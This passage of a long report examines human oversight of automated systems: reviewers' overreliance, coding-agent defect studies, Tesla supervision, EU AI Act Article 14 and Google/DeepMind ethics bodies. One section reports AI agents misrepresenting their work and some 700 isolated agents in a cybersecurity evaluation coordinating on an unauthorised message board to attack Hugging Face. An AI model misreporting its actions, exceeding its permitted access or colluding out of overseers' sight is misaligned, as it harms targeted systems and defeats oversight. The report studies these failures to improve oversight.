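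Making people think before they accept an answer also helps. In an experiment with 199 participants that Jarmak describes, Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance this way but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. The council could have caseworkers record their own decision before they see the software's, at least for a sample of claims. It shouldn't drop the practice just because staff dislike it, but it should check whether they start entering arbitrary decisions to get past the screen.

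### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the score would, on average, have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

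The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers had run the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
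| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. The participants who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often automate a task once the software does it better than their staff.

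*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023. The loss returned in a follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

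According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either case.

These results don't show that organisations should remove their reviewers. Most of the experiments scored average performance, whereas a reviewer may be there to prevent a rare disaster. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight can achieve: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects errors, or the person and AI together do better than either alone. An organisation should say which of these it expects from its reviewers, because only the third requires the pair to beat the AI's average score. The follow-up found better results where people and AI did different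 parts of a task. The council might get more from its caseworkers by giving them unusual claims than by having them check all the routine ones.

### Drivers who supervise a car

Cars offer a large test of supervision outside the laboratory. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove Teslas with Autopilot or the more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta, leaving out four in German.

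Tesla requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to act and accept responsibility for the car. The researchers compared these instructions with what drivers said they did, partly to check the tracing condition of meaningful human control. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping one. These are counts of remarks, so they don't show what share of drivers broke the rule.

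The car checks for hands by sensing force on the steering wheel, which a driver can supply while looking away from the road. One driver rested their hands below the wheel on quiet highways and, when a warning appeared, would "jiggle the wheel a little bit to make the prompt go away". Others satisfied the sensor with the weight of one hand.

Drivers often paid less attention to the system they trusted more. Several were "hyper aware", as one put it, with the Beta but relaxed with Autopilot, which had rarely failed. Relaxing is dangerous when the driver has to supervise the system, though it would be reasonable for a passenger. Some drivers, however, felt more alert with automation because they no longer had to make constant small corrections and could watch the traffic further ahead.

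The drivers who discussed responsibility accepted it, and one expected that blaming Autopilot would fail in court, but accepting responsibility doesn't shorten a driver's reaction time. The interviews can't show how quickly these drivers would have taken over, and the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since the researchers recruited through Tesla groups on social media. A manufacturer that wants to rely on drivers as a safeguard should measure their takeover times on a test track, after an hour of uneventful driving, and compare them with the time they would have to prevent a crash.

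### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is harder to supervise because it may take dozens of actions before anybody checks them. Organisations mostly deal with this by keeping agents under close human control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

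Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well such evaluation works by planting errors. They gave 36 people who could program in Python six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a *silent defect* in the other two, where the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

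In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. Feedback and practice probably help, but participants still missed about half the defects minutes after learning what they had overlooked.

Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer who asks staff whether they have checked an agent's work properly will therefore learn very little from a "yes". Frequent use of agents didn't help participants fix the silent defects, but programming skill did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of them and beginners 17%.

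Participants seemed more alert after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These groups are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is a reason to spread planted errors through the year instead of holding one annual test.

A better display might help people find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 participants each. In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists every step the agent takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

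The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A company testing such a display needs to count how many planted errors users catch, because speed and user confidence alone would have made this one look like a success.

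*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to supervise while the agents work. Constant supervision may be right for actions nobody can undo, but it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that the developers also oversaw agents in advance, by restricting what an agent could do and agreeing a plan with it. Restrictions set in advance don't depend on anyone paying attention while the agent works.

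An agent's accuracy is not enough to predict how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy could end up needing about a third more reviewers than expected.

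Supervisors may also not know there is anything to review. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' reports of agents that departed from their instructions, includes cases where agents misrepresented what they had done. In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

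A stop button is of little use to a supervisor who wrongly believes each agent is working alone. Companies can test for this kind of ignorance by having a test agent break a rule harmlessly, such as by sending an unauthorized message, and timing how long supervisors take to notice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on benefits or screen job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

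- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

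The list covers most of the conditions a caseworker needs, but it doesn't mention time and sets no minimum for any of the abilities. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is particularly weak. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects. A provider could satisfy the wording with a paragraph in the manual, which wouldn't show how many errors the reviewers would catch.

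A technical standard could fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have drafted one on logging, transparency and human oversight, numbered prEN 18229-1. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Buyers should check whether the final text sets thresholds, because if providers only have to document their oversight measures, compliance won't show whether a person can control the system.

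Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed it to the same dates as Article 13, which for software that decides on benefits means 2 December 2027. An organisation that buys a system before then can write its own test into the contract. For the council's software, with its error rate of 2%, the test might be this:

Before the software goes live, and every year afterwards, an outside tester adds 5,000 settled claims to the caseworkers' queue over ten weeks. In 100 of them, the tester has replaced the right decision with a wrong one. Caseworkers must correct at least 70 of these and wrongly change no more than 40 of the other 4,900. Four times a year, the tester also orders an unannounced stop, and the software's payments must end within ten minutes. After any failure, the council decides claims without the software until its staff pass a repeat test.

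The two thresholds for caseworkers have to be set together. If caseworkers catch 70 of 100, the bottom of the confidence interval for *h* is about 60%. At that value, *f* has to stay below 1.2%, and with 40 wrong changes the top of the confidence interval for *f* is just under that limit. If the supplier improves the software, the council has to recalculate both thresholds.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

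Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like Article 14 can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore offer a safeguard that doesn't work, which makes faulty or controversial systems look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who approved the decision.

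Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main protection. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof about the safeguard from wronged claimants to the agency.

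The problem persists. In remarks to the Financial Times, Green described overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a "human in the loop" is still becoming the default safeguard in US government policy.

Green acknowledges evidence that people sometimes catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff used a risk score when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They had other information about the families, which fits the York post's advice on independent sources.

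Jarmak points out that a programmer reviewing an agent's code can see the exact change, test it and delay its release, while an official working from a risk score with people waiting can't. Green's conclusion about government therefore doesn't necessarily apply to code review. But the programmers who missed so many silent defects had most of the same advantages, so Jarmak is right that each organisation must test its own reviewers.

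Gaube and colleagues argue instead that checking single decisions is only one layer of oversight. Other people can look at results over weeks, notice that the software refuses too many claims from one group, and have it retrained or withdrawn. This kind of review doesn't depend on a tired caseworker spotting one bad refusal among hundreds, but it comes too late for the people the software has already refused.

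Defenders of oversight rules can also point out that, without reviewers, an agency might use the same faulty software with no check at all. But this supports having a reviewer only if the reviewer reduces harm, and most agencies that rely on reviewers have no figures for errors caught or wrong overrides. Green's objection applies most strongly to these agencies, and much less to one that plants errors to test its staff, publishes the results and switches the software off when they fail. Green wants agencies to produce similar evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

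## Whether written principles change what engineers and companies do

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on whether a written code of ethics changes the decisions of people who build software. It tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people in computing. The ACM describes its code as "a basis for ethical decision making", and the researchers knew of no earlier test of that claim.

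### The ACM experiment

The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 scenarios.

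Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, the choice was between copying work data onto a personal drive to continue at home and staying late at the office. Another resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen software that brought a car's emissions within the legal limit only when it detected an inspection.

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any scenario between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who hadn't, among either students or professionals. In the Dieselgate scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

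The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer people willing to cheat among those who saw the code to 24 points more. The researchers would have needed about 360 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. Some scenarios also left almost no room for the code to improve students' choices. For example, only one of the 34 students who hadn't seen the code chose to take the data home.

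Participants who weren't shown the code had still read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line appeal. This made any effect of the code harder to detect. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, and those given the code read it once, for a fictional company. A real employer could train staff in its code and discipline those who broke it.

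Even with these limits, it is fairly safe to conclude that a company shouldn't expect much from publishing a text and asking its engineers to read it. The ACM code is much longer and more detailed than Sage's or DeepMind's principles, so it is hard to see why reading the shorter principles would do more. In comments published by NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill still called an up-to-date code "an admirable thing", but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

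The students' answers suggest that knowing about a real scandal may influence what engineers do. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had agreed. The researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so students who follow the news may be more cautious, or may have learned mainly that cheats get caught. But an employer could easily test the idea by giving half its new engineers an account of a real disaster and the other half a list of principles.

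Research outside software is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. They also note that Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers about the software but didn't take their concerns to the authorities. Those engineers already knew something was wrong, but they lacked someone who would listen and had the power to stop it.

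### What practitioners report

Unlike the ACM experiment, surveys and interviews cover real workplaces. Ville Vakkuri and colleagues (2020) surveyed 211 software companies for *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* and found a gap between published guidelines and what companies did. A survey can show how common a practice is if the companies that respond are typical. But it's hard to tell from a survey whether guidelines caused the practice, because companies that already take ethics seriously may be more likely to adopt guidelines.

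An earlier study by Vakkuri, Kai-Kristian Kemell and Pekka Abrahamsson (2019) had more encouraging results for ethical tools. They followed five student projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method for ethical decisions borrowed from business ethics. The students took more responsibility for ethical questions, even when they didn't personally want to use the method. Five projects without a comparison group are weak evidence, but RESOLVEDD may have had more effect than the ACM code because the students had to apply it, not just read it.

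Interviews are better for finding out why principles fail to reach a product. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Most commonly, companies acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press, and problems went unaddressed because nobody was accountable for them.

Qinghua Lu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers for *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022). The interviewees found ethics principles too broad to guide their work. Teams often assessed ethical risks once and then forgot about them, although a system that keeps learning can develop new risks. They also left ethical requirements out of their specifications, or wrote them as general aims that nobody could check. Such a team would benefit more from a set threshold,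 and someone to judge whether the system meets it, than from another principle.

Sanna Ali and colleagues studied people companies employ to work on AI ethics. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), they describe companies whose policies, practices and outcomes have little to do with one another. Ethics workers had no formal power over product teams, whose managers cared most about performance figures. They had to win colleagues over one at a time, as "ethics entrepreneurs", often at high personal risk. Ali and colleagues think the risk may be greatest for workers from marginalised groups, whom AI ethics is supposed to protect.

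In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a former researcher similarly describes spending several months trying to make the company keep its commitment not to support autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for contracts without such limits. The researcher asked senior people known for caring about AI ethics and safety to act, and nearly all of them declined. This account comes from only one side of the dispute, the side that lost, but it fits what Ali and colleagues found, because the researcher had a written commitment to cite but no procedure for invoking it.

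People who agree to an interview about AI ethics, or who write publicly about resigning, probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do and may be more frustrated. Interviews therefore can't show how many teams ignore their company's principles. A large company could get better evidence by making an ethics review compulsory in randomly chosen teams first and comparing how many products those teams and the others changed or delayed.

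### Five questions for an ethics body

Companies often respond to such problems by setting up a board, council or team. An outsider can judge how much power it has by asking five questions:

- **Who appoints it?** Members who owe their seats to the head of a product have a reason to go easy on that product.
- **What does it see, and when?** A board that first hears of a system at the launch can only comment on it.
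- **Can it stop a release?** If it can only advise, the company should publish how often it rejects the advice.
- **To whom does it report?** A manager whose bonus depends on a launch is a poor recipient for bad news about it.
- **Who can dissolve it?** A body that can be closed overnight has to consider whether each criticism is worth the risk.

A bad answer to one question can outweigh good answers to several others, as happened with the Streams reviewers when the app moved to Google. The following comparison covers four other bodies at DeepMind and Google.

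| Question | Ethics board promised in 2014 | Ethics and Society unit, 2017 | Google's Responsible Innovation team, 2018 | Responsibility team, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Undisclosed | DeepMind | Google | Google |
| What does it see? | Reportedly long-term questions | AI's effects on society | Projects that teams submit | Google's models, for risk testing |
| Can it stop a release? | Undisclosed | No | It sometimes did | Unclear |
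| To whom does it report? | Undisclosed | DeepMind | Global affairs, from 2022 | Global affairs, from September |
| Who can dissolve it? | Undisclosed | DeepMind | Google | Google |

### DeepMind's ethics bodies

Google promised DeepMind an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board had convened in early 2016, but that its members and the subjects they discussed were still unknown. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch thought DeepMind should name the members or at least explain why it wouldn't.

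According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said the board focused on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which he described as a problem for the next 10 to 30 years. If so, the board had little to do with the products of 2017. Outsiders can't tell whether it was an active critic or barely met. Secrecy may have helped its members speak freely, but DeepMind could have published their names and the board's decisions while keeping the discussions private.

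DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit was more open about who was involved. Its outside fellows were unpaid, according to Wired's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*. They therefore had no fee to lose if they criticised DeepMind, but the company also couldn't ask for much of their time.

The unit's main weakness was its limited view of DeepMind's own work. Quartz found no indication that the unit would examine this work, and its researchers worked in parallel with the product teams, so they could have published good research on accountability without knowing what DeepMind was about to release.

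Lomas also questioned whether a company that hopes to profit from AI could fund impartial research on its ethics. The unit's promise not to influence the studies it paid for partly addressed this concern, but a funder can also shape research by choosing the topics. A programme on hospital contracts, for example, would be more likely to embarrass DeepMind than an equally rigorous one on the far future of AI.

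DeepMind's leaders wanted firmer protection for the company as a whole. They negotiated with Google for years over a more independent structure, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how the talks ended. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. The founders believed that a single corporation shouldn't control powerful AI. Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so it had little financial reason to agree.

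Alphabet called off the talks about DeepMind's independence in April 2021. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, told staff on a video call that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Unlike the unpaid fellows, executives can stop a release, but they would be judging the work of a company that Google owned and funded.

### Google's own reviewers

Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used the company's algorithms to analyse drone footage. Google then introduced AI principles and, in 2018, set up its Responsible Innovation team to apply them. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Wired article from January 2024, reports that the team had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023.

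The team sometimes blocked projects. It stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis programs that people could have used for deepfakes. One of its reviews also led Google to limit how its Bard chatbot used personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. These decisions are better evidence that written principles can change products than any survey is, because the company complied when a team applying the principles objected.

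However, most Google teams could choose whether to ask for a review, whereas every project had to have a privacy review. Teams with the most questionable products therefore had the most reason not to ask. The figure of 500 reviews doesn't show how many risky projects went unreviewed.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Employees objected to one of the members, and the company dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

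Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she was fired. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, to try to stabilise them (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*).

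Samy Bengio, a manager whom members of the Ethical AI team had come to see as a key ally, resigned in April. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports a Google spokesman's statement that the company had hundreds of people working on responsible AI, with more than 200 publications in the previous year. Neither figure shows whether those people were free to publish a paper that criticised a Google product.

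In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. The company said this would make governance more centralised. Some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers.

The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left the role in January 2024, and Google transferred about 90% of the staff to trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of its services. A spokesman said the change would strengthen their work but declined to say how Google would handle future reviews. By then, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council was reviewing the most advanced models, including Gemini.

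### The move of August 2026

DeepMind lost more of its separate identity in August 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote DeepMind's account of the AlphaFold release, took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three engineers told Fortune that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Google was also under commercial pressure because its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late.

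Later that month, Google told staff that DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, would move to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the reorganisation to early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

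Staff on DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team told managers that moving the team out of DeepMind would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini developers were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products.

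Google had made almost the opposite argument two years before. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". A central team may well work better now that Google puts AI into most of its products. But if closeness to the developers was a good reason for the first move, Google should explain how the team will keep that access after the second.

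Staff have a further reason to worry, because the division also lobbies legislators. The team might find that an unreleased model gives useful advice on making a toxin in the same month that their colleagues are telling legislators that Google's safeguards work. Their shared boss would prefer not to have that finding in writing. Google could reply that the boss also has reason to take a warning seriously, because a scandal would ruin the lobbying.

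The Responsible Innovation team's experience is inconclusive. The team continued to review hundreds of projects after its own move to global affairs, so a transfer need not end a team's work. But Google split the team up less than two years after the move.

Outsiders can't yet know which way the 2026 move will turn out, but Google could publish figures that would help them to judge:

- how many days before release the team receives each new Gemini model;
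- how many releases its findings have delayed or changed;
- how often a manager has overruled it.

A fall in the first two after September would support the staff's fears, and steady numbers would support Google's answer.

### OpenAI and Axon

OpenAI's board had far more power than any of DeepMind's bodies. It controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it did in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors lost their seats. The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know*, a review of Mallaby's book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, places this board and the Streams reviewers among the governance experiments that failed. The Streams reviewers failed because they had no formal power over Google, whereas OpenAI's directors had formal power but couldn't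 use it against staff and investors who were free to go elsewhere.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that could only advise. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the company announced a plan for Taser-carrying drones in schools, although the board had voted against even a small trial of such drones with the police. Nine members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project. The resignations hurt the company because the members' names and advice were public. Members of DeepMind's undisclosed board could have resigned in protest without the public knowing.

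### Ethics washing, or a standard to cite

*Ethics washing* is the charge that companies publish principles and appoint boards to look responsible and avoid regulation. Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, warned that ethics was becoming an easy alternative to law. Quartz had made a related complaint earlier, when the Ethics and Society unit began, accusing large technology companies of making a show of ethics "while producing little of value". Its example was the Partnership on AI, which it said had done little in months besides retweeting its own board members.

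The charge contains two claims, one about motive and one about effect. Outsiders can rarely prove a motive, and it differs between the 2017 sets. The IEEE asked legislatures and courts to clarify who is liable for AI systems, which suggests it wasn't trying to keep them out. Sage and DeepMind made no comparable request in their principles. Motives can also differ within a company, where a researcher may write the principles sincerely and a lobbyist may find them convenient.

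Principles didn't permanently prevent regulation. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's SB 53 took effect in 2026. Principles may have delayed or weakened these laws, but nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the principles. The charge that principles are only decoration is easier to test against a single company, by checking whether its principles ever made it give anything up. Google's reviewers blocked products, so its 2018 principles affected what the company did for at least some years. There is no similar evidence for Sage's principles or those of the Ethics and Society unit.

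On the rival view, principles give employees and critics a standard to hold a company to. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to end its military contracts. Time, which revealed the letter, reported that the workers described military work as contrary to Google's own AI principles. That is a stronger complaint than a personal objection to war, because the company had already agreed to the standard.

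Google dropped its pledge on weapons from its principles in 2025 and later signed a deal with the Pentagon. By May 2026, more than 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against the deal, as Fortune (2026) reported, and DeepMind workers in the Communication Workers Union were demanding that the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military stop using Google's AI. A union can negotiate and strike, so staff can put pressure on the company regardless of how its principles are worded.

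OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts. Fortune found that Anthropic was the only leading AI lab to have refused. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a decision that Anthropic was challenging in court. Google and Microsoft had also published AI principles, so having published principles doesn't explain which companies signed. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that a company can hold to a limit even when it loses business by doing so, but not that a written principle made it do so.

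Project Maven suggests that employees can also influence a company's principles. Google adopted its principles after staff protested against the project, partly as a concession to them. A small team then used the principles to keep refusing projects for several years after the protests ended. On this evidence, principles can fairly be called ethics washing when nobody inside the company has the power to apply them, which was not true of Google's while its reviewers were blocking releases.

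Outside critics can hold a company to a principle only if they find out about a breach. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say in public. Google could protect legitimate secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model, and still add a contract exception letting employees tell a named outside body when they believe the company has broken one of its published principles.

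## Withdrawing a principle, and when the law holds a company to it

An employee can't report a breach of a principle that the company has already deleted. Google removed its pledge on weapons from its AI principles in 2025, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Four questions show how firmly a published principle binds its author:

- To whom did the company make the promise?
- Did anyone rely on it, for instance by handing over money or data?
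- Who can sue over a breach or inspect the company's records?
- Can the company change the text alone?

A gym that advertises "fair prices" has promised nothing definite. If its contract fixes a member's fee for a year, the gym needs the member's agreement to change it, and the member can sue over an increase.

The same questions make *accountability*, which Sage and the IEEE both included in their five principles, somewhat more concrete. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question them, judge them and see that they face consequences. Sage's principle doesn't specify a forum, and the IEEE left the question of liability to legislatures and courts. Readers can test a company's claim to be accountable by asking who can demand an explanation from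 it and what that person can do if the explanation is bad.

### Google's list of 2018

Google published seven AI principles in June 2018, after the staff protests against Project Maven. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions, as Coldewey reported in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018). The fourth, "Be accountable to people", promised opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal. It also put Google's AI under "appropriate human direction and control". Google's *AI Principles* then listed four things the company would not design or deploy:

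1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.
3. Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The first ban had an exception for cases where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three had none.

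The list didn't rule out all military work. Pichai said Google would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, according to BetaNews' *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI* (2018). But in 2018 the principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract, according to former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

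Judged by the four questions, the list was still weak. Google addressed it to the public, gave nobody a right to inspect its contracts, and ended it with the sentence "this list may evolve". Google had therefore reserved the right, from the first day, to change the text without anyone else's agreement.

DeepMind had an older and stronger promise, made in a contract. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out military or intelligence use of its technology. A contract gives the other party standing to object, but here the other party was the people selling DeepMind, and Google then employed DeepMind's founders. The parties to a contract can normally agree to drop a term, and staff who joined later had no say.

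### The text of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the two versions on the points most relevant here.

| Matter | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose main purpose is to injure people | No specific limit |
| Surveillance | None that violates accepted norms | No specific limit |
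| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Work should stay consistent with them |
| Weighing benefits against risks | A general aim, beside three bans without exceptions | The test for all work |

The change from "control" to "oversight" is easy to miss. Google had promised that its technologies would be under control, and oversight is only an arrangement that may not achieve that result.

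Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users and that bodies such as the G7 had published common frameworks. Hassabis and James Manyika, who wrote the post, also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

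Only the argument about competition is a reason to drop a ban on weapons. The spread of common frameworks might justify a shorter text, but that text could still have included the ban. The post didn't mention the removal of the pledges on weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about the pledges, a spokesperson referred the agency to the same post, according to Fortune (2025).

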